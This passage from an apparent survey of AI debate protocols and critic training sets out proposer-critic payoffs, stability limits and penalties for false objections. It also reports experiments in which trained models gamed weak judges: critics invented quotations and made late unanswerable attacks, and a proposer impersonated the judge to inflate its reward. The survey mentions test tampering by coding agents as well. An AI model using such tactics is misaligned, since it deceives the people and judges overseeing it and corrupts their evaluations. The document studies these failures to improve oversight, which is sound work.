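1. The proposer says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into sub-claims.
2. The critic gives a joint probability distribution for which sub-claims are true.
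3. A trusted random draw from this distribution makes each sub-claim true or false, and these values determine whether the current claim comes out true.
4. The proposer's payoff is a weight times (outcome − p), where the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false, and p is the critic's probability for the current claim. The sign is reversed if the proposer said "too high", and the payoff is zero if it said "about right". The critic's payoff is the exact opposite.

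The proposer then chooses a sub-claim for the next round. In the last round, human judgment supplies the outcome.

Suppose the critic gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and the proposer says this is too low. Ignoring the weight, the proposer gains 0.3 if the claim is true and loses 0.7 if it is false. If the claim's real probability is 0.7, the proposer's average gain is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. If it is 0.9, the average gain is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.2, which equals the critic's error.

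The critic's estimate therefore determines the penalty for a failed challenge, so nobody has to choose it in advance. Here the reward R is 0.3 and the penalty L is 0.7, so the break-even probability L/(R + L) is 0.7, the same as the critic's estimate. In general, a challenger who says "too low" gains on average only if the claim is more probable than the critic said. A challenge made at random against accurate estimates gains nothing on average.

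In the prime-number example, suppose the proposer has chosen ten ranges that look equally likely to contain the factor. The critic can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 0.9 probability of being true, but the conclusion that N is prime is false in every draw, as the critic said. The proposer knows no more about the ranges than the critic does, so it has no profitable bet, and the critic can now use its knowledge that a flaw exists without having to locate it.

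### What stability rules out

A dishonest critic could make the same statement about a proof in which all ten steps are true. Each of the critic's estimates would be wrong by only 0.1, so the proposer would gain little by disputing any of them. In this protocol, an unfounded objection takes the form of vague doubt spread over many sub-claims, and the protocol limits it by restricting the arguments a proposer can use.

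The restriction is called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from those answers is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 60 research papers support it, and the proposer says that 40 do. The claim is false only if at least 10 of those 40 papers fail to support it. To make the claim look certainly false, a critic would have to give the 40 papers an average probability of at least 10/40, or 0.25, of not supporting it, so ρ = 4. If an argument instead requires all ten of its steps to be true, a 0.1 probability of error in each step is enough, so ρ = 10.

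The weights depend on ρ, which the designer chooses in advance. The last round has a weight of 1, the round before it 1/ρ, the one before that 1/ρ², and so on. If a dishonest critic misstates its beliefs at the beginning, either the critic or the human judge eventually has to tell the truth. The growing weights ensure that an honest proposer gains more in the round when that happens than it lost in all the earlier ones.

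A proposer loses on average if it uses an argument more sensitive than ρ allows, even when the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish correct arguments of that kind from false ones. They describe stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety, because an honest critic can defeat a false argument even without stability.

Barnes doubts that this solves the original problem. Replying to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes says that the protocol does not handle the examples that first illustrated obfuscated arguments. It excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The hard part was recognizing the honest arguments among the suspicious ones, since it was always possible to reject them all.

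Barnes was discussing the first version of the protocol. A revision in July 2026 corrected a definition of stability that had caused an error in the main theorem. The objection still holds under the new definition. If all of a proof's n steps must be true, dividing the proof differently does not help, because the sensitivities of the levels multiply to about n. The protocol then saves little or nothing compared with checking every step.

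The difference in payoff between honesty and dishonesty is also small. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 in the theorem, an honest proposer is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/4⁴, or 1/256, while a proposer that always lies can be held close to zero. A single bet in the last round can win or lose up to 1. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5 across debates, it takes about 65,000 debates for a difference of 1/256 to reach twice the standard error of the average.

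The critic may also need a lot of computing power. The theorem shows that a good critic exists whose effort is a fixed multiple of the proposer's, but the bound on that multiple includes the factor q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. That factor is 128 for two sub-claims and more than 10 billion for ten. The critic's strategy may depend on the proposer's, and it wins on average over many questions rather than on each one.

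### Training models to play the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in a version of prover-estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The proposer and critic both started as the same one-billion-parameter Llama model, and Guan and Hou later tried models with three and eight billion parameters. Two stronger commercial models acted as the judge.

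The critic did not learn to give accurate probabilities. Its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The proposer hardly changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate, the critic gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level even though it had access to the passage, and the proposer's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

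Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable by ordinary training. That may be true, but their experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from simpler ones. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. A critic that always outputs 0.5 may just be unable to do the task. They did not test any obfuscated arguments.

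The experiment is even weaker evidence about the effect of penalizing challenges, because the critic never received the protocol's payoffs. Guan and Hou instead trained it directly on the judge's verdicts using the Brier score. They recommend checking that the critic can estimate probabilities and that the proposer can divide a claim sensibly before training the two together, and their results do suggest that designers should do this.

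### Sampling a sub-claim

In a newer protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the proposer divides its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The critic needs neither the location of the flaw nor a probability for each sub-claim. It can demonstrate that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, it draws one sub-claim at random and the debate continues with that one. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim. The proposer wins if its answer matches the person's, and otherwise the critic wins.

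Sensitivity here is the same quantity as ρ. To calculate it, the critic gives each sub-claim a weight so that every set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the sub-claims' weights under this condition. In the example with 60 papers, the critic gives a weight of 1/10 to each of the 40 papers said to support the claim. Any 10 of these weights add up to 1, and all 40 add up to 4.

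The critic draws sub-claims in proportion to these weights. If the conclusion is false, the proposer's false sub-claims must have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of 4, so the critic has at least a 1 in 4 chance of drawing one. If the proposer instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single error overturns it. The sensitivity is then 50, which exceeds the limit of 4, so the critic wins immediately.

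With three levels, the chance of staying on a false claim all the way to the judge is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. In general, it is at least 1/ρᵈ for d levels. The guarantee holds for every false answer and every proposer strategy. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average and only for a critic that has adapted to the proposer.

The critic has a 1 in 64 chance of a catch on each run and can repeat the process. About 300 runs give a 99 percent chance of at least one catch. If each claim has 60 sub-claims, checking every claim at the bottom of three levels would take 216,000 judgments.

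Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking people questions without using any information about how they reach their answers. If every step has a sensitivity of at least 4 and there are three levels, a checker that is right 90 percent of the time needs at least 52 questions. However capable the critic is, each question about such an argument therefore has a low chance of success, unless the critic has some other way to locate the flaw.

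### How small the penalty has to be

Suppose a designer adds a penalty L for each failed run, gives a reward R for a catch, and lets the critic decline to take part for a payoff of zero. An honest critic that is certain the answer is false, but has no idea where the error is, can count on a success rate of only 1/64. Taking part pays on average

(1/64)R − (63/64)L

which is negative when L is above R/63. A penalty of more than about 1.6 percent of the reward can therefore silence a critic that is right. The 1 in 64 is a minimum, so the critic can afford a larger penalty if the proposer has made more errors than it needed to. If half of the sub-claims available to the draw are false at every level, the chance rises to 1 in 8 and the limit to R/7.

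Under the ordinary zero-sum reward, the critic receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This critic's average reward for taking part would be −62/64, or about −0.97, so it would do better to decline if declining gave a reward of 0. Li and colleagues' original protocol avoids this problem because the critic cannot decline.

The same calculation gives very different limits for other rules. The table uses a reward of 1 and a payoff of zero for silence, and the last two rows are for a judge that never errs.

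| What the critic has to do | Chance that a baseless challenge wins | Chance that a well-founded challenge wins | Largest penalty that leaves a well-founded challenge worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the debate at a faulty step | at most 2% | at least 98% | 49 |
| Sample sub-claims (sensitivity 4, three levels) | 0% | at least 1.6% | 0.016 |
| Pick one of ten sub-claims blindly, three times | 0% | 0.1% | 0.001 |

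The penalty for a failed challenge can be large when the critic can point to the error and the judge can check it, but it has to be tiny when the critic knows only that there is an error somewhere.

The sampling protocol lets a critic choose a sub-claim it knows to be false, and a critic that can do so at every level is certain to win. Raising the penalty to equal the reward would not deter these critics, but it would deter those that have to sample. The protocol would then catch only the flaws that critics can locate, which would bring back the obfuscated arguments problem.

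A failed run is also weak evidence about whether the critic had good grounds. The critic always fails when the proposer's answer is correct, but a critic that follows the rules may still fail 63 times out of 64 when the answer is false. A support-based penalty is easier to apply here than in most debates, because the designer can check whether the critic calculated the weights correctly and used a fair random draw.

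### Charging once for many runs

A designer can apply an outcome-based penalty once per batch of runs. The critic wins the batch if any run catches an error. The last column of this table shows what happens when the judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of true claims at the bottom level and its mistakes are independent.

| Runs in the batch | Chance of catching a false answer, at least | Largest penalty per batch (R = 1) | Chance of rejecting a correct answer |
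|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.016 | 1% |
| 64 | 63% | 1.7 | 47% |
| 300 | 99% | about 110 | 95% |

Batching lets an honest critic bear a normal penalty, but it also multiplies the judge's mistakes. Li and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming that human judgment is always correct. In practice, other reviewers would have to confirm each catch, which would help only if they did not make the same mistakes as the first judge.

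A dishonest critic wouldn't need 300 runs, because it could steer each run toward the kind of claim the judge most often gets wrong. A trusted program could prevent this by making the random draw itself, but then a critic that knows where the error is could not point to it.

A designer could offer both options with different penalties. A critic that names a specific sub-claim as false would receive an ordinary penalty if that sub-claim turned out to be true. A critic that suspects an error but cannot locate it could ask the program for a random draw, without being penalized if the draw was unsuccessful. A small deduction for every draw could account for the judge's time, but with sensitivity 4 and three levels it would have to be less than 1/64 of the reward, or less than 1/128 for a critic that is only 50 percent sure the answer is false.

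## Training experiments where false objections carry no extra cost

The formal protocols assume that critics play as well as possible. Most experiments with real models have used a simpler game, in which the critic's reward depends only on the judge's ruling and is no lower for a failed objection than for agreeing with the proposer. Critics in this game learn to object to nearly everything. How much this matters depends on whether the proposer still learns to give correct answers.

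### How often untrained critics invent flaws

Language models raise some false objections before anyone trains them to win debates. Elasky and colleagues measured how often this happens on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and programming contest problems. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a model sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In a contest problem, a program has to pass hidden tests. One model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model was the judge.

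| Critic | Task | False alarms (share of all cases) | Missed flaws (share of all cases) | Share of objections that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | puzzles | 0.8% | 8.3% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | puzzles | 1.7% | 20.2% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | programs | 3.0% | 17.3% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | programs | 3.5% | 7.2% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | programs | 10.7% | 13.0% | 33% |

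(The paper counts agreement with the proposer as the positive answer, so it labels false alarms "false negatives" and missed flaws "false positives".)

Every critic was more likely to miss a flaw in an incorrect program than to invent one in a correct program. But most of the proposers' programs were correct, so the critics had more chances to raise false alarms than to find real flaws. As a result, one in three of the smallest critic's objections was to a correct program.

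In many of the false alarms about programs, the critic made a mistake while tracing the code by hand. In one case, the critic forgot that a counter goes down at the end of each loop and concluded that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the trace. Elasky and colleagues think such mistakes are rarer on puzzles because a made-up rule has to fit several worked examples, while a made-up trace looks plausible to anyone who doesn't run the code. This is a reasonable guess, but no model attempted both kinds of task, and the two puzzle figures represent only one and two false alarms.

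These critics could agree with the proposer instead of objecting, and the instructions for the programming tasks warned them that they would lose if they disputed a solution the judge found correct. Under these conditions, the judge wrongly rejected fewer correct answers after reading the critic's opening statement than after reading the answer alone, in all five pairings of debater and judge.

A false alarm is most dangerous when the judge accepts it without checking. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct rulings without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. These figures come from an AI reviewer that labeled samples of the judge's explanations. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so the size of the drop matters more than the exact percentages.

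### A critic that learns to attack everything

Training can push the rate of false alarms much higher. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to debate the harder problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. The judge was a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in some runs and a fixed copy of the debaters' own model in others. In the short format, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic replied. The long format added a response from the proposer and a second reply from the critic.

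The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the small judge, it did better than a proposer trained without a critic but worse than one trained on the true answers. In the long format, however, the small judge's rulings became far less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

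The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It insisted that a solution was incomplete or fell short of a proof, whether or not anything was missing. In the long format, it also learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The researchers blamed two features of the game. The critic always gained by persuading the judge to reject a solution and had no reason to be honest, and it had the last word in both formats. They suggested penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They had not tested either idea and were unsure whether these changes would solve the problem or just lead critics to use subtler tricks.

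The suggested penalty would require the judge to decide which critiques are spurious, since a proposer has an incentive to call all of them spurious. But strong language had already swayed this judge. The proposer would also need a turn after the critic's last one. Otherwise the penalty would miss the late attack, which is the worst of these tactics.

The proposer could keep improving because training compares its attempts at a problem with one another. Suppose the judge comes to reject 90 percent of correct solutions and 98 percent of wrong ones. A correct solution then earns 0.10 on average and a wrong one 0.02, so training still favors correct solutions, although the difference is small and easily lost in noise.

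With the same numbers, a fixed penalty can quickly become too small. If the judge upholds 30 percent of invented objections when training starts, a penalty of about 0.43 times the critic's reward is enough to cancel the average gain from making them. Once the judge upholds 90 percent, the penalty has to be 9 times the reward. A penalty applied from the start might keep the critic from discovering these tactics, so it could work better than the same penalty added later.

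The published results come from a single random seed. The researchers also put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic. This weakens the comparison of accuracies more than it weakens the finding about the critic, which behaved similarly with both judges.

### Debate with more capable models

Kenton and colleagues found that debate had a clearer benefit and that the critic did less damage. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The model played both proposer and critic under different instructions and could reason privately before writing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a smaller model that stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67 percent of the held-out problems on its own.

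| What determined the proposer's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

By this measure, debate recovers about 45 percent of what training loses when it relies on the judge instead of the true answers. The improvement is only two percentage points. The paper puts the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9 percent, but this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

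The critic's larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. In one wrong solution, it wrote that "Bob", the critic's name, could find no flaws, although that run had no critic. About 90 percent of solutions contained such impersonations when training was 30 percent complete, and nearly all did at 60 percent.

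With a critic, the proposer did not develop this habit, although it still relied on shortcuts. The judge's rulings stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Staying near the peak matters because a designer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic still learned to object to almost everything. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, as instructed, but by the end it rarely did. Kenton and colleagues also tried instructions that asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution, and critics trained with either set of instructions ended up behaving the same. This happened because a quibble that wins even one of the judge's votes gets a higher reward than agreement does.

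The more adversarial instructions did contain a useful idea. They told a critic that could not find a mistake to point the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking. A critic can do this without making a false claim, and the judge loses only the time spent checking.

Late in training, the critic relied on two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, for example over whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles occasionally won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

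The judge in this experiment had to rule only on the final answer, and a solution that skips a step may still reach the right one. An objection about a skipped step can therefore be true without showing that the answer is wrong. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than confirming that the step was skipped.

This judge could detect at least some bluffs. In one problem, the proposer was asked to find every x for which three expressions involving logarithms form a geometric sequence, and it correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic claimed that the proposer had contradicted itself about the case in which the first expression is zero. The judge worked through that case, found that the proposer had handled it correctly, and ruled against the critic.

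Kenton and colleagues also matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25 percent of training and the proposer after about 40 percent. They saw no clear sign of the cycles expected in the inspection game. In that game, the critic has less incentive to object as answers improve, whereas this critic never lost anything by objecting.

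### Bluffing to a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, to see what happens when the judge can't work out the answer for itself. The critic now relied mainly on bluffs, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold type and capital letters. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying errors.

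Letting the proposer give a rebuttal made the weakened judge's rulings more reliable and brought the proposer's accuracy close to what it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The style of the debate did not improve, since the proposer also began to use capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference in preliminary trials.

A rebuttal can partly substitute for a penalty, because it lowers the chance that a bluff succeeds. An invented quotation is especially easy to expose, since the proposer can point to what the solution says. Rebuttals probably matter more once critics have learned to bluff. Elasky and colleagues, whose critics had no debate training, found that adding rebuttals changed at most 6 percent of verdicts in the three pairings where debate helped the judge.

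The order of the turns may also matter. In the MATH experiment, the long format included a rebuttal but the critic spoke last, and the judge's rulings still got worse. With the weakened Gemini judge, the proposer spoke last and the rulings improved. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different models and problems, but it fits the MATH researchers' view that speaking last gives the critic an unfair advantage.

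### Limiting the length of critiques

Even the normal judge tended to favor long arguments, so in preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning.

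All three word limits kept training stable and led to similar peak accuracies. With the 150-word limit, the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer remained accurate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless the designer restricts it.

Unlike a penalty for false objections, a word limit applies equally to true and false objections. It is easy to enforce, since a program can count words without knowing who is right. It also removes the critic's most effective way of bluffing this judge. But some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain, especially to a judge that is weaker than the critic. A critic that finds such a flaw has to leave out part of the explanation, and the judge may then reject an objection it would have upheld with the full explanation.

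The limit therefore reduces the success rate of bluffs, but also reduces that of sound objections to some extent. The loss for sound objections seems to have been small in these mathematics problems, since a critic can often identify a wrong step in a sentence or two. It could be much larger for a long research report or a large program. A designer could measure the loss by planting flaws that need explanations of different lengths and checking how many the judge still recognizes under each limit.

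### Draws and true labels

A designer can reward agreement instead of increasing the penalty for false objections. Kenton and colleagues tried letting debates end in a draw, which would let a critic avoid losing when it finds no flaw. In preliminary trials, debates that allowed draws performed about as well as training without a critic or worse, as did debates with a critic that did not learn. This is weak evidence against rewarding a critic for not objecting, because the result depends on the size of the reward for a draw and on when the critic can claim one.

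They also tested whether the critic bluffed because it lacked ability. They stopped training the proposer and trained only the critic, using one of two rewards based on the true answers. When rewarded for assessing the solution correctly itself, the critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. It improved only slowly when rewarded for the judge reaching the right verdict after reading the critique.

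So the critic could recognize flaws but had trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's rulings may have been too random to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial verdict. In either case, an outcome-based penalty would often fall on critics that had correctly found a flaw. Scoring the critic's own assessment avoids this problem, but it requires a way to determine who was right without relying on the judge's ruling.

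### More critiques or harsher critiques

A critic may be able to win without learning to. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this by selecting from many samples instead of training. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model acted as the judge, estimating the probability that each solution was correct. Choosing the solution the judge rates highest imitates the pressure that training puts on a proposer, and choosing the critique that lowers the judge's rating most imitates the pressure on a critic.

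When the judge saw only the solutions to programming problems, selecting its favorites lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, a critique helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy. For the Lean proofs, using more computation on the solutions worked better than debate.

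Selecting the harshest critiques made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. In a follow-up analysis in the comments on the post, averaging the judge's ratings over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging critique added very little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. If this holds for training, a designer could avoid rewarding bluffs by not training the critic to win.

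In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than training without a critic. Both results could be right, because Arcadia Alignment selected the best samples for one question at a time, so a trick that works on every question had no special advantage. Training rewards such tricks, and Kenton and colleagues found that the ability to fool a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A proposer trained for long enough may learn to get past any fixed critic.

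False objections can also hurt the critic that makes them. The critics in the Arcadia Alignment experiment could not reason in private and were forbidden to concede, so they often announced several flaws and then admitted that these were not real. By the time such a critic found a real flaw, the judge had become suspicious of the critic. Letting the critic reason in private would remove many of these false starts without the need for a penalty.

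A judge can also accept a correct objection for bad reasons. One program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network. The smallest relevant star has a center connected to two outer points, and the walk starts at the center. The first step reaches one outer point. Each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes four more steps on average, for a total of five, but the proposer's formula gave six.

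One critique tried this case but miscalculated the true answer as six, and concluded that the formula happened to give the right answer. The judge still gave the program a 59 percent chance of being correct. Another critique miscalculated the answer as four, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The case does prove the formula wrong, but the critic's arithmetic was wrong too. An outcome-based penalty would not penalize this critique, so it would not teach the critic to calculate more carefully.

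### The case for letting critics lie

Kenton and colleagues tolerate the critic lying during training because they keep only the proposer's first response afterward. The more aggressively the critic looks for flaws, the more confidence a surviving solution deserves. The critic's attacks will probably also work better when the solution has a real flaw, which gives the proposer a reason to avoid flaws.

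On this view, it is acceptable for the game to favor the critic. The critic sees the solution before writing and can tailor its attack, so the proposer has to write a solution convincing enough to withstand any objection the critic raises. If the judge rejects some correct solutions, that counts as caution.

Kenton and colleagues are more worried about rewarding bad work, because its effects may spread. Their example is a coding agent that finds it can pass its tests by altering them. If this earns the agent a high reward often enough, it may learn that the ends justify the means and apply that lesson to other tasks. A critic that exposes the tampering keeps training from rewarding it. They also note that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. A penalty that makes a critic hold back a doubtful but correct objection would weaken that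 effort.

Some of the experimental results support this argument. In the MATH experiment, the proposer kept improving while the judge rejected more and more of its correct solutions. In another test with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The proposer soon began solving the problems correctly anyway. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge's rulings got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary instructions.

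But Kenton and colleagues are uncomfortable with the crude tactics their critic learned, which they regard as hacking the judge. They also worry that the word limits they needed may block substantive critiques and let subtle flaws through.

The collapse without word limits is the best evidence against leaving critics unrestricted. With unlimited space, the critic won almost regardless of whether the solution was correct, so the proposer had little to gain from being correct. In the successful runs, the critic could still lie, but it had to keep its objections short. A penalty for false objections is one alternative to a word limit. It would allow long, sound explanations, but unlike a word limit, which can be enforced by counting words, it would require the judge to recognize which objections are false.

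Elasky and colleagues prefer a selective critic. They recommend rewarding objections that a judge can check, such as an input on which a program fails, and allowing the critic to agree when it finds nothing wrong. Their experiments involved no training, so they don't show whether a proposer would learn more from such a critic than from a relentless one.

The argument for leaving false objections unpenalized also applies only when the critic isn't used after training. When a critic helps people review code or label answers, they see its false objections directly.

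Even in training, some of what the critic learned remains after its statements are discarded. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles, so the updates that rewarded invented quotations also changed the network that writes the solutions. They mention that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, and that separate networks would double the memory required. They also fear that rewarded test tampering can spread to other tasks. If it can, rewarded lying might spread from the critic's role to the proposer's. A designer could check for this by training with shared and with separate networks, then comparing the proposer's honesty on unrelated tasks.

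## Training experiments that penalize false objections

Several groups have trained critics that lose reward when they cite a flaw that does not exist. Most of these critics earn reward for assessing the work correctly or helping to improve it. They gain nothing from the proposer's defeat, so they are not debaters. The penalty is based on evidence more reliable than a weak judge's opinion, such as expert ratings, an answer key or test results.

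### More bugs caught, more bugs invented

OpenAI's CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that reviews code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The same programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, following instructions that favored accurate, complete and concise critiques without trivial complaints. The researchers trained a separate model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as CriticGPT's reward. The penalty for inventing a bug therefore depended on how much the raters marked critiques down for it, rather than on a value the researchers set directly.

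Critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, partly because a list of ten suspected problems is more likely to contain the real one than a list of two. Training on the rankings made CriticGPT more cautious than ChatGPT. It made fewer false claims, but its critiques could be less complete on code with bugs that people had already noticed. McAleese and colleagues attribute this incompleteness partly to CriticGPT's caution and partly to its having had less training than ChatGPT.

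A search step let them change the balance after training. For each program, the system wrote 28 critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of comments

Suppose a critique with two comments has a predicted rating of 1.0, and one with five comments has a rating of 0.4. The system keeps the critique with the higher total, which is the rating plus λ times the number of comments. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so it keeps the short critique. With λ = 0.3 they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it keeps the long one. λ is effectively a bonus for every objection, true or false, so it offsets part of the penalty for false ones. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced between two and five comments on average. Higher settings made the critiques more complete but also led to more invented bugs.

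OpenAI does not know which setting is best. The critiques are meant to help people rate ChatGPT's answers, and those ratings then train ChatGPT. To find the best setting, OpenAI would have to collect ratings and train a model separately for each one, which was too expensive.

Programmers who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones, which was a better tradeoff than CriticGPT achieved at any setting of λ.

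Every program in the main tests had a known bug, so these results do not show how often the critic objects to sound code. A further test on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless gives some indication. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer and the critique together, and in 24 percent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second rater working without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. So the critic found many flaws that people had missed, but about three quarters of its objections in this test concerned something minor or nonexistent.

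### Checking whether the cited flaws exist

The most direct penalty for invented flaws comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to review mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the flaws it finds and gives the proof a score s′. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error. Mathematicians scored the same proofs, and the verifier's reward for a score was

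R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the mathematicians' score. The reward also required the right format.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof a 0 received full reward even if it had invented every flaw it listed. An outcome-based penalty misses such unfounded objections because the verdict is right.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier doesn't have to judge the proof. It checks whether the cited flaws are real and whether they justify the score. Its rating, R_meta, is 0 if all the cited flaws are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If none are, the rating is 1, or 0.5 if the analysis is badly expressed or gives a score that does not fit its findings. The new reward multiplies everything together:

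R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The false proof that N is prime deserves a 0. A verifier gives it a 0, with the objection that step 1 fails because N is even. The score is right, so the old reward was 1. But N ends in 7, so the meta-verifier gives the analysis a 0, and the new reward is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The table shows other cases, assuming that the format is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

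| Proof | Verifier's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal error | Cites the real error, scores 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fatal error | Cites the real error and an invented one, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fatal error | Cites only an invented error, scores 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal error | Finds nothing wrong, scores 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | Finds nothing wrong, scores 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
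| Sound | Invents a minor error, scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The multiplication also changes when a doubtful objection is worth making. Suppose the verifier assigns probability q to a minor error in an otherwise sound proof. If it cites the error, it receives 1 if the error is real and 0 if not, for an expected reward of q. If it passes the proof, it receives 0.5 if the error is real and 1 if not, for an expected reward of 1 − 0.5q. Citing the error therefore has the higher expected reward when q is above 67 percent. Under the old reward, the threshold was 50 percent because citing an imaginary minor error still earned 0.5. For a suspected fatal error, the threshold is 50 percent under both rewards. The check may therefore suppress some doubtful objections to minor errors, but it gives the verifier no new incentive to omit a possible fatal error.

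The rating rules are also fairly lenient toward a verifier that detects that a proof is wrong but cannot find the error. Read literally, they give 0.5 to an analysis that scores the proof 0 but cites no flaw, because the score does not match the findings. A guess about the error's location earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected rating only when the guess has more than a 50 percent chance of being right.

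### How much the check improved the analyses

The average quality of the verifier's analyses of held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier rated this quality, and its ratings were also part of the training reward, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The average also includes analyses that cite no flaws, so it does not measure the share of cited flaws that were invented.

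Some outside evidence suggests that the verifier works. Shao and colleagues used it to train a model that writes proofs, and mathematicians who graded that model's best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A verifier that mostly fooled its checker would probably not have produced such a model. But this result reflects the whole system, so it does not isolate the effect of penalizing invented flaws.

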